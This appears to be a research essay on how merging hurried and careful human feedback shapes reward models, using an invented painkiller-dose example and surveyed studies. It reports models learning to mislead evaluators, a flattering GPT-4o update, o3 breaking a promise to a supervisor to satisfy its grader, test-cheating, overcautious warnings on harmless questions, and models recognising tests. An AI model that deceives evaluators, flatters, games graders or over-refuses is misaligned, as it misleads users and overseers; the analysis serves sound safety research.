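A liking for polish can make someone prefer the worse answer most of the time, which no positive β can do. Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One answer is plain and correct, and the other is polished, confident and wrong. Careful evaluators look up the dose and favour the correct answer with log-odds of +1.5, so 82% of them choose it. Hurried evaluators mostly notice the polish and have log-odds of −1.2, so only 23% of them choose the correct answer. These invented numbers show how the mixture behaves.

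If 20% of the labels are careful, the share that favours the correct answer is

0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.35.

The reward model fits this by scoring the wrong answer about 0.6 points higher. To find how many careful labels would reverse the result, let s be their share and solve

s × 0.82 + (1 − s) × 0.23 = 0.5,

which gives s ≈ 0.46. Below 46%, the merged labels teach the model to prefer the wrong dose. Among ten labels, chance might still produce a majority for the correct answer. Among ten thousand with the same mixture, it practically can't.

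Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found a similar bias in ratings of earlier language models. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound assertive or cautious, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a sample. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors, and did so more often when an answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), though the researchers couldn't tell which influenced which. In a related experiment, the crowdworkers gave lower ratings over 97% of the time to planted answers taken from a different question, so they were not simply ignoring the text.

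*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides more direct evidence that effort can push errors in one direction. In the study, people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. When they had to correct each label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections. They left more errors in place but also made fewer unnecessary changes, so the extra work made them more likely to accept labels in general. This pressure may be weaker in preference comparisons, where choosing either answer usually takes the same number of clicks. It would return if raters had to write a justification for rejecting the more polished answer.

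People can also find a false argument as convincing as a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with AI assistants that argued for assigned answers. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right did so 38% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so they judged the arguments only by reading them, as a hurried rater does.

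Comparisons between laypeople and experts are less clear. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople liked all the chatbots almost equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. The sample is tiny, and the laypeople may have lacked knowledge rather than care.

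*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on four qualities of a summary, including its consistency with the source text. On consistency, the crowd's typical ratings agreed with the experts' less than expected by chance (an alpha of −0.35), while an AI judge, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. Part of the difference may come from how people used the scale, since the crowd's most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' varied. But a crowd that gives similar scores for fluency and consistency provides little information about whether a summary is true.

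Votes from public websites show smaller leans. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Controlling for which models wrote the answers, they found that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. An 11% increase in odds raises a 50% chance of winning to about 53%, a far smaller lean than in the painkiller example.

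Zilinskas and colleagues also caution against treating these preferences as mistakes. A longer answer may be more complete, and adjusting the site's ranking for presentation did not make it a better measure of the models' abilities. Presentation correlates with winning votes, but this does not show that visitors chose polish over accuracy.

Citations offer a sharper test, since a reader can open a source and see whether it supports the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI models with web search. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Many voters probably noticed the citations without checking them. However, the analysis is correlational, and voters may have preferred answers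 with many citations for other reasons.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently from the website's visitors. In the larger of its two datasets, with 102 researchers and 12,249 comparisons, a typical increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In the other, annotators with doctoral-level training penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, although length still influenced their choices. Both groups' higher standards can't be attributed to perceived stakes alone, because they knew their subjects and judged answers to different kinds of question from the website's visitors.

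Together, these studies make it plausible that hurried evaluators favour appearance, but they don't show how strong that preference would be in a developer's low-stakes data.

A reward model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer used it. The researchers then rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Across these pairs, the features on average correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The imbalance in the training labels is a likely cause, but the researchers did not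 retrain the models without it to measure how much it contributed.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how hidden context affects what a reward model learns. Hidden context could be the evaluator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also includes the evaluator's situation in hidden context. Perceived stakes count as hidden context when they change how an evaluator compares two answers but aren't apparent from the question and answers.

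Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that merged training ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to c) over the other answers c.

The probabilities here come from the whole mixture of evaluators. According to the theorem, the reward model scores *a* higher than *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count.

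The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of answers, and evaluators who compare every pair equally often. It also assumes that the model can assign any score to an answer without changing the others. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace earlier versions of the result to work on ranking from paired comparisons, starting with Ernst Zermelo.

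The proof begins with the scores s that best fit the data. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the match. Setting the derivative with respect to s(a) to zero gives

sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(c)))) = sum of P(a preferred to c),

where both sums run over the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets each other answer once. The right side is the number it actually gets, which is proportional to its Borda count.

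Suppose that a has a higher Borda count than b but a score no higher than b's. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against any third answer, and that a wins at most half its comparisons with b. So a's predicted wins can't exceed b's. But predicted wins must equal actual wins, and a has more of those, so a must have the higher score. The same argument with a and b swapped proves the other direction. An answer that never loses would need an infinite score, so the theorem also allows a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

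The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, an answer's score also depends on which other answers are in the set. Suppose evaluators rank the correct painkiller answer, the polished wrong one, and a copy of the polished one with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below the original. The 55% of evaluators who are careful rank the correct answer first, and the other 45% rank it last.

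| Answer | Against correct | Against polished | Against misspelled | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Polished and wrong | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Misspelled and wrong | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The polished wrong answer gets the highest score, although most evaluators prefer the correct one. Easy wins over an inferior copy of itself raise its score. A misspelled copy of the correct answer would help the correct answer in the same way. This matters for AI training because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, language models produce many variants of the same answer. The number of variants in the data reflects how the developer sampled them as well as what people want.

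Halpern and colleagues add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which leads to a different voting rule. In the table, the correct answer would then beat both wrong ones and come first. In the earlier example with 20% careful labels, however, a majority vote would turn a 65% preference for the wrong answer into a unanimous one and discard the careful minority's labels.

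Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on each pair of answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With only two answers, the majority winner is also the Borda winner, so the painkiller example comes out the same under either result.

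One set of parameters produces all the scores, which is a more serious departure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model restricted to weighted sums of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every evaluator prefers the first. The model must fit all the comparisons at once, so a pattern across many other pairs can outweigh unanimous agreement on one pair.

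### Counting votes instead of weighing losses

Merging can give a bad result even if every evaluator judges correctly for their own situation. Suppose 80% of the people who ask about the painkiller are writing a quiz, and 20% are about to take it. All of them use the same words. Compared with the plain correct answer, polish is worth 2 to everyone, while the wrong dose costs a quiz writer 1 and a patient 100. The polished wrong answer is therefore worth 2 − 1 = +1 to a quiz writer and 2 − 100 = −98 to a patient. Its average value is

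0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−98) = −18.8.

If everyone votes for the answer that suits them better, the polished wrong answer gets 80% of the votes. The reward model then scores it about 1.4 points higher, although it is much worse on average.

If the error's harm to a patient were 3 instead of 100, the votes would be the same, but the polished answer would be better overall, worth −1 to a patient and +0.6 on average. A reward model trained only on the votes cannot distinguish the two cases. When the harm is 100, the plain answer is better on average once slightly more than 1% of the people asking are patients, but it wins the vote only if more than 50% are.

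This problem remains even when evaluators sometimes choose at random. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who would lose 10 points and someone who would lose 98 both choose the safer answer almost every time, so their votes look the same. Halpern and colleagues explain that even with only two answers and exact knowledge of how often each wins, you generally can't tell from comparisons which has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when evaluators always pick the answer they value more, no method that deterministically learns scores from their comparisons can always rank the answers correctly by average value.

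The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students about university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for university. Feedback from this majority teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little reading, but some low-income students may never learn about grants that could help them afford university.

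Averages have a drawback too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, since a few strong opinions could then outweigh everyone else's. This objection is weaker for a drug overdose, because other people can estimate the physical injury. The votes don't include that estimate, however, so someone has to supply it.

### When the case for merging holds

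The usual argument for merging is that careful labels are scarce and more data gives better estimates. This is sometimes true of random errors. Suppose two answers are almost equally good and β is 0.25 for hurried evaluators. Hurried evaluators then favor the better answer by a margin only about a quarter as large as careful evaluators do. Because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, about 16 hurried labels provide as much evidence as one careful label.

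Merging them without weights is less efficient still, because each hurried label adds as much random variation as a careful one. If there are k hurried labels for each careful label, the merged data picks the better answer more reliably than the careful labels alone only when

(1 + βk) / √(1 + k) > 1, or k > (1 − 2β) / β².

For β = 0.25, adding hurried labels helps only if there are more than eight for each careful one. Adding fewer makes the result less reliable, even though no hurried evaluator is biased. If β is 0.5 or higher, any number of hurried labels helps. This calculation applies to a pair that both groups judge. In practice, much of the value of casual feedback comes from covering questions no expert has judged, where even a noisy label is better than none.

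Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which merged training ranks answers by their average value. Hidden context must disturb each answer's value independently and with the same distribution, and small disturbances must be possible. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions, but a liking for polish doesn't, because it raises the apparent value of polished answers in particular.

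Merging feedback is also safer when the settings agree on which option is better. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if one option is better than another in every hidden context, a reward model trained on unlimited merged data gives it the higher score. Quiz writers and patients would both choose a correct answer over an equally polished wrong one, so merging their votes on that pair does no harm. The proof relies on the Borda result, and a real reward model with shared parameters may not satisfy its assumptions.

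The best argument for merging is that the reward model's input includes the question, which can indicate the stakes. A patient may write "I'm about to take this", while a quiz writer may mention a quiz. The model can then learn to favour accuracy for the patient and polish for the quiz writer. If careful evaluators supplied 80% of the labels on patients' questions, about 70% of those labels would favour the correct answer. The model could learn to favour correct answers to patients even if most labels in the whole dataset came from hurried people judging quiz questions.

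People often leave out the detail that would reveal the stakes. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had three AI models examine 3,580 questions from datasets used to test chatbots, and all three agreed that 1,881 needed more context. "Is coffee good for you?", for instance, has a different answer for someone with high blood pressure. When evaluators received invented but plausible details about the person asking, the share of judgments based on surface qualities such as style fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The count covers missing context of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often the missing detail concerns the stakes.

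A question can make the user's stakes obvious without showing how carefully the evaluator judged the answers. Visitors to a voting website may judge answers to a patient's question as quickly as answers to one about films. If all the labels on patients' questions come from hurried evaluators, only 23% will favour the correct answer, and the model will learn to prefer the incorrect one, however well it recognises medical questions. What the model learns about high-stakes questions therefore depends on the share of careful labels among them, and a high share elsewhere in the dataset can't make up for a low one there.

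For the painkiller question, the defence holds if patients and quiz writers word the question differently, careful evaluators supply more than 46% of the labels on patients' questions, and the reward model learns to score answers to those questions differently. If both groups use the same wording, the defence holds only if the labels favour the answer that is better on average for everyone who asks, counting each person's loss at its full size. The example doesn't meet this condition, because 80% of the votes go to an answer with an average value of −18.8.

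Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how well a reward model separates two kinds of feedback when it can read the prompts. They trained models on a public dataset in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
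|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. Jailbreak prompts are a hard case because their wording often disguises the danger. One asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The evaluators in this experiment followed different instructions, whereas those in the painkiller example differ in how closely they check answers. But the difficulty is similar when a patient and a quiz writer ask about a dose in the same words, because nothing in the prompt shows which kind of judgment should apply.

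## Whether a trained model carries the low-stakes standard into high-stakes work

An assistant trained on merged feedback might learn two standards of care and check drug doses more closely than film suggestions. To do that, it has to recognise which kind of question it faces. Otherwise it might learn a single habit, such as answering everything fluently and confidently, and apply it to questions about drugs.

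Some invented numbers show what could tip the balance. Suppose that checking an answer loses 1 point of reward on a film question, because users dislike slower and more qualified replies. On a drug question it gains 5 points, because pharmacists notice the errors it prevents. If 10% of training questions concern drugs, a model that always checks earns, compared with one that never checks,

0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points per question.

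A model limited to one habit would learn to skip the check, even for drug questions. If 20% of the questions are about drugs, the figure becomes +0.2, and the same model would learn to check every answer, including those about films. Depending on the mix of questions, the model can therefore apply the low standard to dangerous questions or the high standard to trivial ones.

A model that checks only its answers about drugs does better than either, earning 0.5 points per question with 10% drug questions and 1 point with 20%. Training therefore rewards a model for telling the settings apart. The model may still not learn to do this if the questions look alike or a general habit is easier to learn.

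Researchers have looked for both outcomes in trained models. They varied what the training rewarded rather than how much evaluators thought was at stake, so their results are indirect evidence about merged human feedback.

### Training against a shallow check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. People then judged samples of the models' work from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

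| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on votes from Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their answers. With the version trained on Arena votes, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Some of the trained model's arguments cited evidence that was not in the story, and others cited only the passages that supported its answer.

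The experiment doesn't show that hurried feedback produces worse models than careful feedback, because the time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, not to anyone whose feedback went into any of the three rewards. Arena's votes are casual, but evaluators' errors rose more in the version that used the second reward model, which was based on judgments from people who could take as long as they liked.

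The programming task comes closest to testing what a model learns from low scrutiny. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators typically tried a program on two or three simple inputs. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between full correctness and people's verdicts. The trained model wrote programs that passed evaluators' own tests but were partly wrong. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

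Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the story experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score arguments only on how they sounded. When the researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

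Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Both models got the shortened stories, so this comparison can't show which of them needed the missing text more. They reran only the version that used Arena votes and did not repeat the human judgments. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

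The two teams disagree about whether it was a bug that the reward model couldn't see the story. Wen and colleagues told their critics that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. The critics replied that no developer would deliberately hide the story from a reward model, and that the paper never mentioned doing so. A reward model that can't see the story is much like a rater who never opens a drug reference, and some of the real labels in merged feedback come from such raters. But in the original experiment effectively all the labels were of this kind, and the model in training usually couldn't have found the right answer anyway. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a dataset in which many evaluators do check.

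Chandna and colleagues accept that models trained on users' feedback have learned to please people in practice. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer account, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

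The trial with users could not have been much of a safeguard, because it relied on the same kind of quick approval as the new training signal. People who reward flattery with a "thumbs up" will probably also prefer the more flattering of two versions. A developer who merges casual feedback into training also needs a test that doesn't depend on it.

The update also encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled users' anger, which can do more harm than praising a film choice. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the model's habit of agreeing with users spread from light conversations to serious ones, because it gives no breakdown of the ratings by topic. People may enjoy agreement when they discuss a serious decision too, so the model could have learned the habit there directly. The contribution of the ratings is also uncertain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how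 the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

### Habits that spread from one subject to another

Researchers can find out whether a lesson spreads by teaching it in only one subject and testing the model on others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this with health. They trained two copies of a model with equal computing power, using the same data for 95% of the training. For the rest, one copy continued with ordinary data, while the other had conversations about health and was rewarded for behaviour such as being truthful, admitting uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risks.

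The copy with the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of the improvements and one of the two declines were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. The score for not cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and a score for avoiding deception rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. In another experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the special 5%, and the model still improved on evaluations about health.

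As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations from many subjects but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the beneficial behaviour improved on seven. Practice with serious questions was therefore not enough to change the model's conduct elsewhere, and the gains depended on what the training rewarded.

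This is encouraging for a developer with only a little careful feedback, since 5% of the data changed behaviour on subjects it did not cover. But the rewards followed criteria written for each conversation, and pharmacists with different habits and levels of patience would give a much less consistent signal. The researchers also compared beneficial rewards with generic ones, which is different from comparing careful and careless feedback, since a careless pharmacist may intend to reward accuracy just as much as a careful one does.

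Bad behavior learned in one task can also carry over to others. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues produced a similar effect by training models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They compared a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning with one that had received the beneficial training. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

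| Evaluation | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the model without earlier reinforcement learning, bad medical advice did about as much damage outside medicine as within it. The damage spread much less in the other model, though Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

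Casual film ratings are much milder training data than dangerous medical advice. Most people who tap "thumbs up" on a decent film suggestion are right to do so, and their feedback doesn't reward falsehoods about drugs. The medical experiment shows that what a model learns in one subject can affect its behavior in another, but it doesn't measure how far a habit of satisfying casual users would spread.

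In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Developers therefore can't assume the 11.3-point gain is typical, and the spread of a bad habit may vary just as much between models.

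### Models that follow the grader

A model can also learn the wrong cue for when to be careful. Suppose that during training, pharmacists check every answer about drugs and nobody checks the answers about films. The model could learn either to be careful when a mistake would hurt someone or to be careful when it expects a check. Both rules produce the same behaviour during training, but only the first would make the model careful when a patient with no means of checking asks about a dose.

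*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect something close to the second rule. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores its outputs. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

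The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in earlier trials, a model that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

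Both copies then received a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
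|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The trend also appeared in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, while results for conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

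Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. Such a model would not follow a single habit everywhere, and its behavior would not divide cleanly by stakes either.

The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Its training differs from o3's, so both results can be correct.

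Variety in training may be one reason a model learns a general strategy. If training covers 20 subjects equally, a trick that works in one subject brings rewards in 5% of training, while a strategy that works in all of them brings rewards throughout.

By this logic, merging feedback from more settings would strengthen whatever evaluators reward in most of them. That could be a good habit, such as looking up facts, if evaluators in most settings notice factual errors. If most evaluators only skim, they would reward confident wording in more settings. A developer would have to measure which of these strategies human feedback rewards most often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

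Højmark and colleagues also changed what a model believed its grader preferred, not how closely it believed the grader checked. A similar experiment could come closer to the problem of merged feedback by teaching one copy of the model that graders verify every dose and another that graders only skim the answer. If the second copy then looked up fewer doses for patients, its care would depend on the grader's scrutiny rather than the patients' risk.

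### Caution on harmless questions

Caution learned on dangerous questions can also spread to harmless ones. A model that has learned to be wary of violence may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and one trained on medical questions may add a warning to a soup recipe that the reader should see a doctor. These mistakes rarely hurt anyone, but they make the model less useful, and people who see a warning on every answer may stop reading them.

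When Siththaranjan and colleagues added harmlessness labels to a reward model's training data, the model agreed slightly less often with people about which answer was more helpful. This shows how a standard learned from one kind of feedback can begin to carry over into another kind of judgment. Some of the lost agreement may reflect real conflicts between being helpful and being safe, rather than needless caution.

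Most of a model's warnings can be unnecessary even if it recognises danger well, because dangerous questions are rare. If 1,000 out of a million questions are dangerous, a model that warns on 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones will give 950 justified warnings and 19,980 needless ones. About 95% of its warnings would then be unnecessary. To judge overcaution, a developer has to measure how often the model warns on harmless questions as well as how many dangerous ones it catches.

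OpenAI's experiment with beneficial behaviour offers some evidence that training can make a model more careful and not merely more cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the gains on health evaluations were largest for factual accuracy, avoiding errors and giving clinically appropriate guidance. They argue that the model's judgment improved and that it was not merely hedging or refusing more. The model given beneficial training on many subjects did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations outside the training data, and significantly worse on three.

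Their examples show that care can be hard to tell from hedging. One user reports itchy eyes and mild congestion every spring and demands a definite diagnosis. The baseline model answers that it is classic hay fever. The model with the special training says that the pattern most strongly fits hay fever, but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. The second answer conveys the uncertainty more accurately, but a user with hay fever gains little from that because the diagnosis is the same. Counting qualified answers therefore would not show whether the model had made fewer mistakes.

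In another example, extra caution clearly helps. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calm films to watch. The baseline suggests five films and some self-care. The other model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually, then suggests some gentle films for someone already on a supervised plan. A developer who sorted feedback by topic might file this request under entertainment. The right response depends on recognising the danger in this particular request, since adding drug warnings to every film suggestion would be unhelpful.

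### Do current models adjust their care?

Recent models can change how careful they are when told to. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested models on five health and mental-health evaluations. Adding an instruction before the questions to give careful, safety-conscious medical guidance raised the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.483, while an instruction to behave like a bad medical adviser lowered it to 0.144. The model with beneficial training improved by about as much with the careful instruction, from 0.455 to 0.548, but its score fell only to 0.336 with the harmful one.

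Stating a numerical penalty for mistakes works less well. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested still answered too many questions when the prompt stated a high penalty. But few patients state a penalty or ask a chatbot to be careful. They may only mention a pill in their hand, and the model has to infer that it should be careful.

Models seem to be improving in situations with serious consequences. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored several models on seven traits, including planning for what could go wrong, and the overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. But the researchers deliberately wrote difficult situations that called for these traits, so a high score could come from a model that weighs the stakes or from one that is equally careful with everything. To distinguish the two, a developer has to vary the stakes while keeping the question the same.

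### A test with matched questions

The test needs factual questions with known answers, each in three versions. For example, "What is the maximum daily dose of this painkiller for a healthy adult?" could be followed by "I'm about to take some", by "It's for a pub quiz", or by nothing. The correct answer has to be the same in all three. If the high-stakes version mentioned liver disease, the right dose would change, and the developer would be comparing two different questions. The added sentences should be of similar length, and each cue should come in several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

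Some test questions should come from subjects that don't sound dangerous. The release year of a film matters little in a quiz but could matter a lot in a copyright dispute. If a model is careful with every question about medicine and careless with every question about film, it has learned to respond to the subject rather than to the stakes.

For each answer, the developer should record three things separately.

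- **Errors.** Someone extracts the factual claim, such as the number of milligrams, and removes warnings and qualifications. A grader who doesn't know which version produced the claim then compares it with the correct answer.
- **Checks.** The model has access to a drug reference, a film database and a calculator. The developer logs whether it opened the right entry and whether its answer matches what it found there. A statement that it has "double-checked" doesn't count.
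- **Calibration.** After the answer is final, the developer asks how likely it is to be right. Of the answers to which a model gives 90%, about 90% should be correct. If the high-stakes cue lowers its stated confidence from 90% to 70% while 90% of its answers are still right, the model sounds more careful but has become a worse judge of its own accuracy.

These records separate outcomes that look similar to a user. The table gives invented results for 720 questions.

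| Version and response | Answered | Wrong | Errors per question | Errors per answer | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes cue | 720 | 72 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High-stakes cue, only the wording changes | 720 | 72 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| High-stakes cue, declines 40% of questions at random | 432 | 43 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| High-stakes cue, checks more | 720 | 43 | 6% | 6% | 10% |

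A model that declines questions at random makes fewer mistakes in total, but each answer it gives is as likely to be wrong as before. If it mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, its errors per answer would also fall, which would be a real improvement in care. A developer who counted only warnings would miss the model in the last row, the one a patient should want.

The number of questions matters because small tests can't detect differences of this size. Suppose the true error rates are 10% and 6%. With n questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

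√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / n) = √(0.1464 / n).

With 100 questions, this is 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to cross the threshold 80% of the time. Setting 0.04 equal to 2.8 × √(0.1464 / n) and solving gives

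n = 2.8² × 0.1464 / 0.04² ≈ 717,

so about 720 questions per condition, or 2,160 answers for all three versions. Telling 10% from 8% would take about 3,200 per condition. A developer who wants to compare every pair of versions and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% needs about 960 questions to detect the four-point difference.

This calculation treats the conditions as separate samples. Using the same questions in each condition can reduce the number needed, since a model tends to struggle with the same questions under every cue. If it gets 6% of questions wrong only with the low-stakes cue and 2% wrong only with the high-stakes cue, an analysis of matched pairs needs about 390 questions. The developer won't know these percentages in advance, so 720 is safer to plan for. Asking the same 100 questions many times is a poor substitute, because it measures performance on those questions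 precisely but gives little information about performance on others.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that stakes have no effect on a model's error rate. With 720 questions per condition and error rates near these, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.8 points either way. An observed difference of zero would rule out a four-point improvement but not a two-point one.

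Models may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test, and submitting the code that users would prefer. A model could similarly infer from a sentence such as "my life depends on this" that someone is measuring its care. The developer would do better to place the cue in a longer, ordinary conversation, for example by having the user mention that they just came home from the pharmacy. The developer can also compare the model's lookups in the test with those in real conversations about the same subjects.

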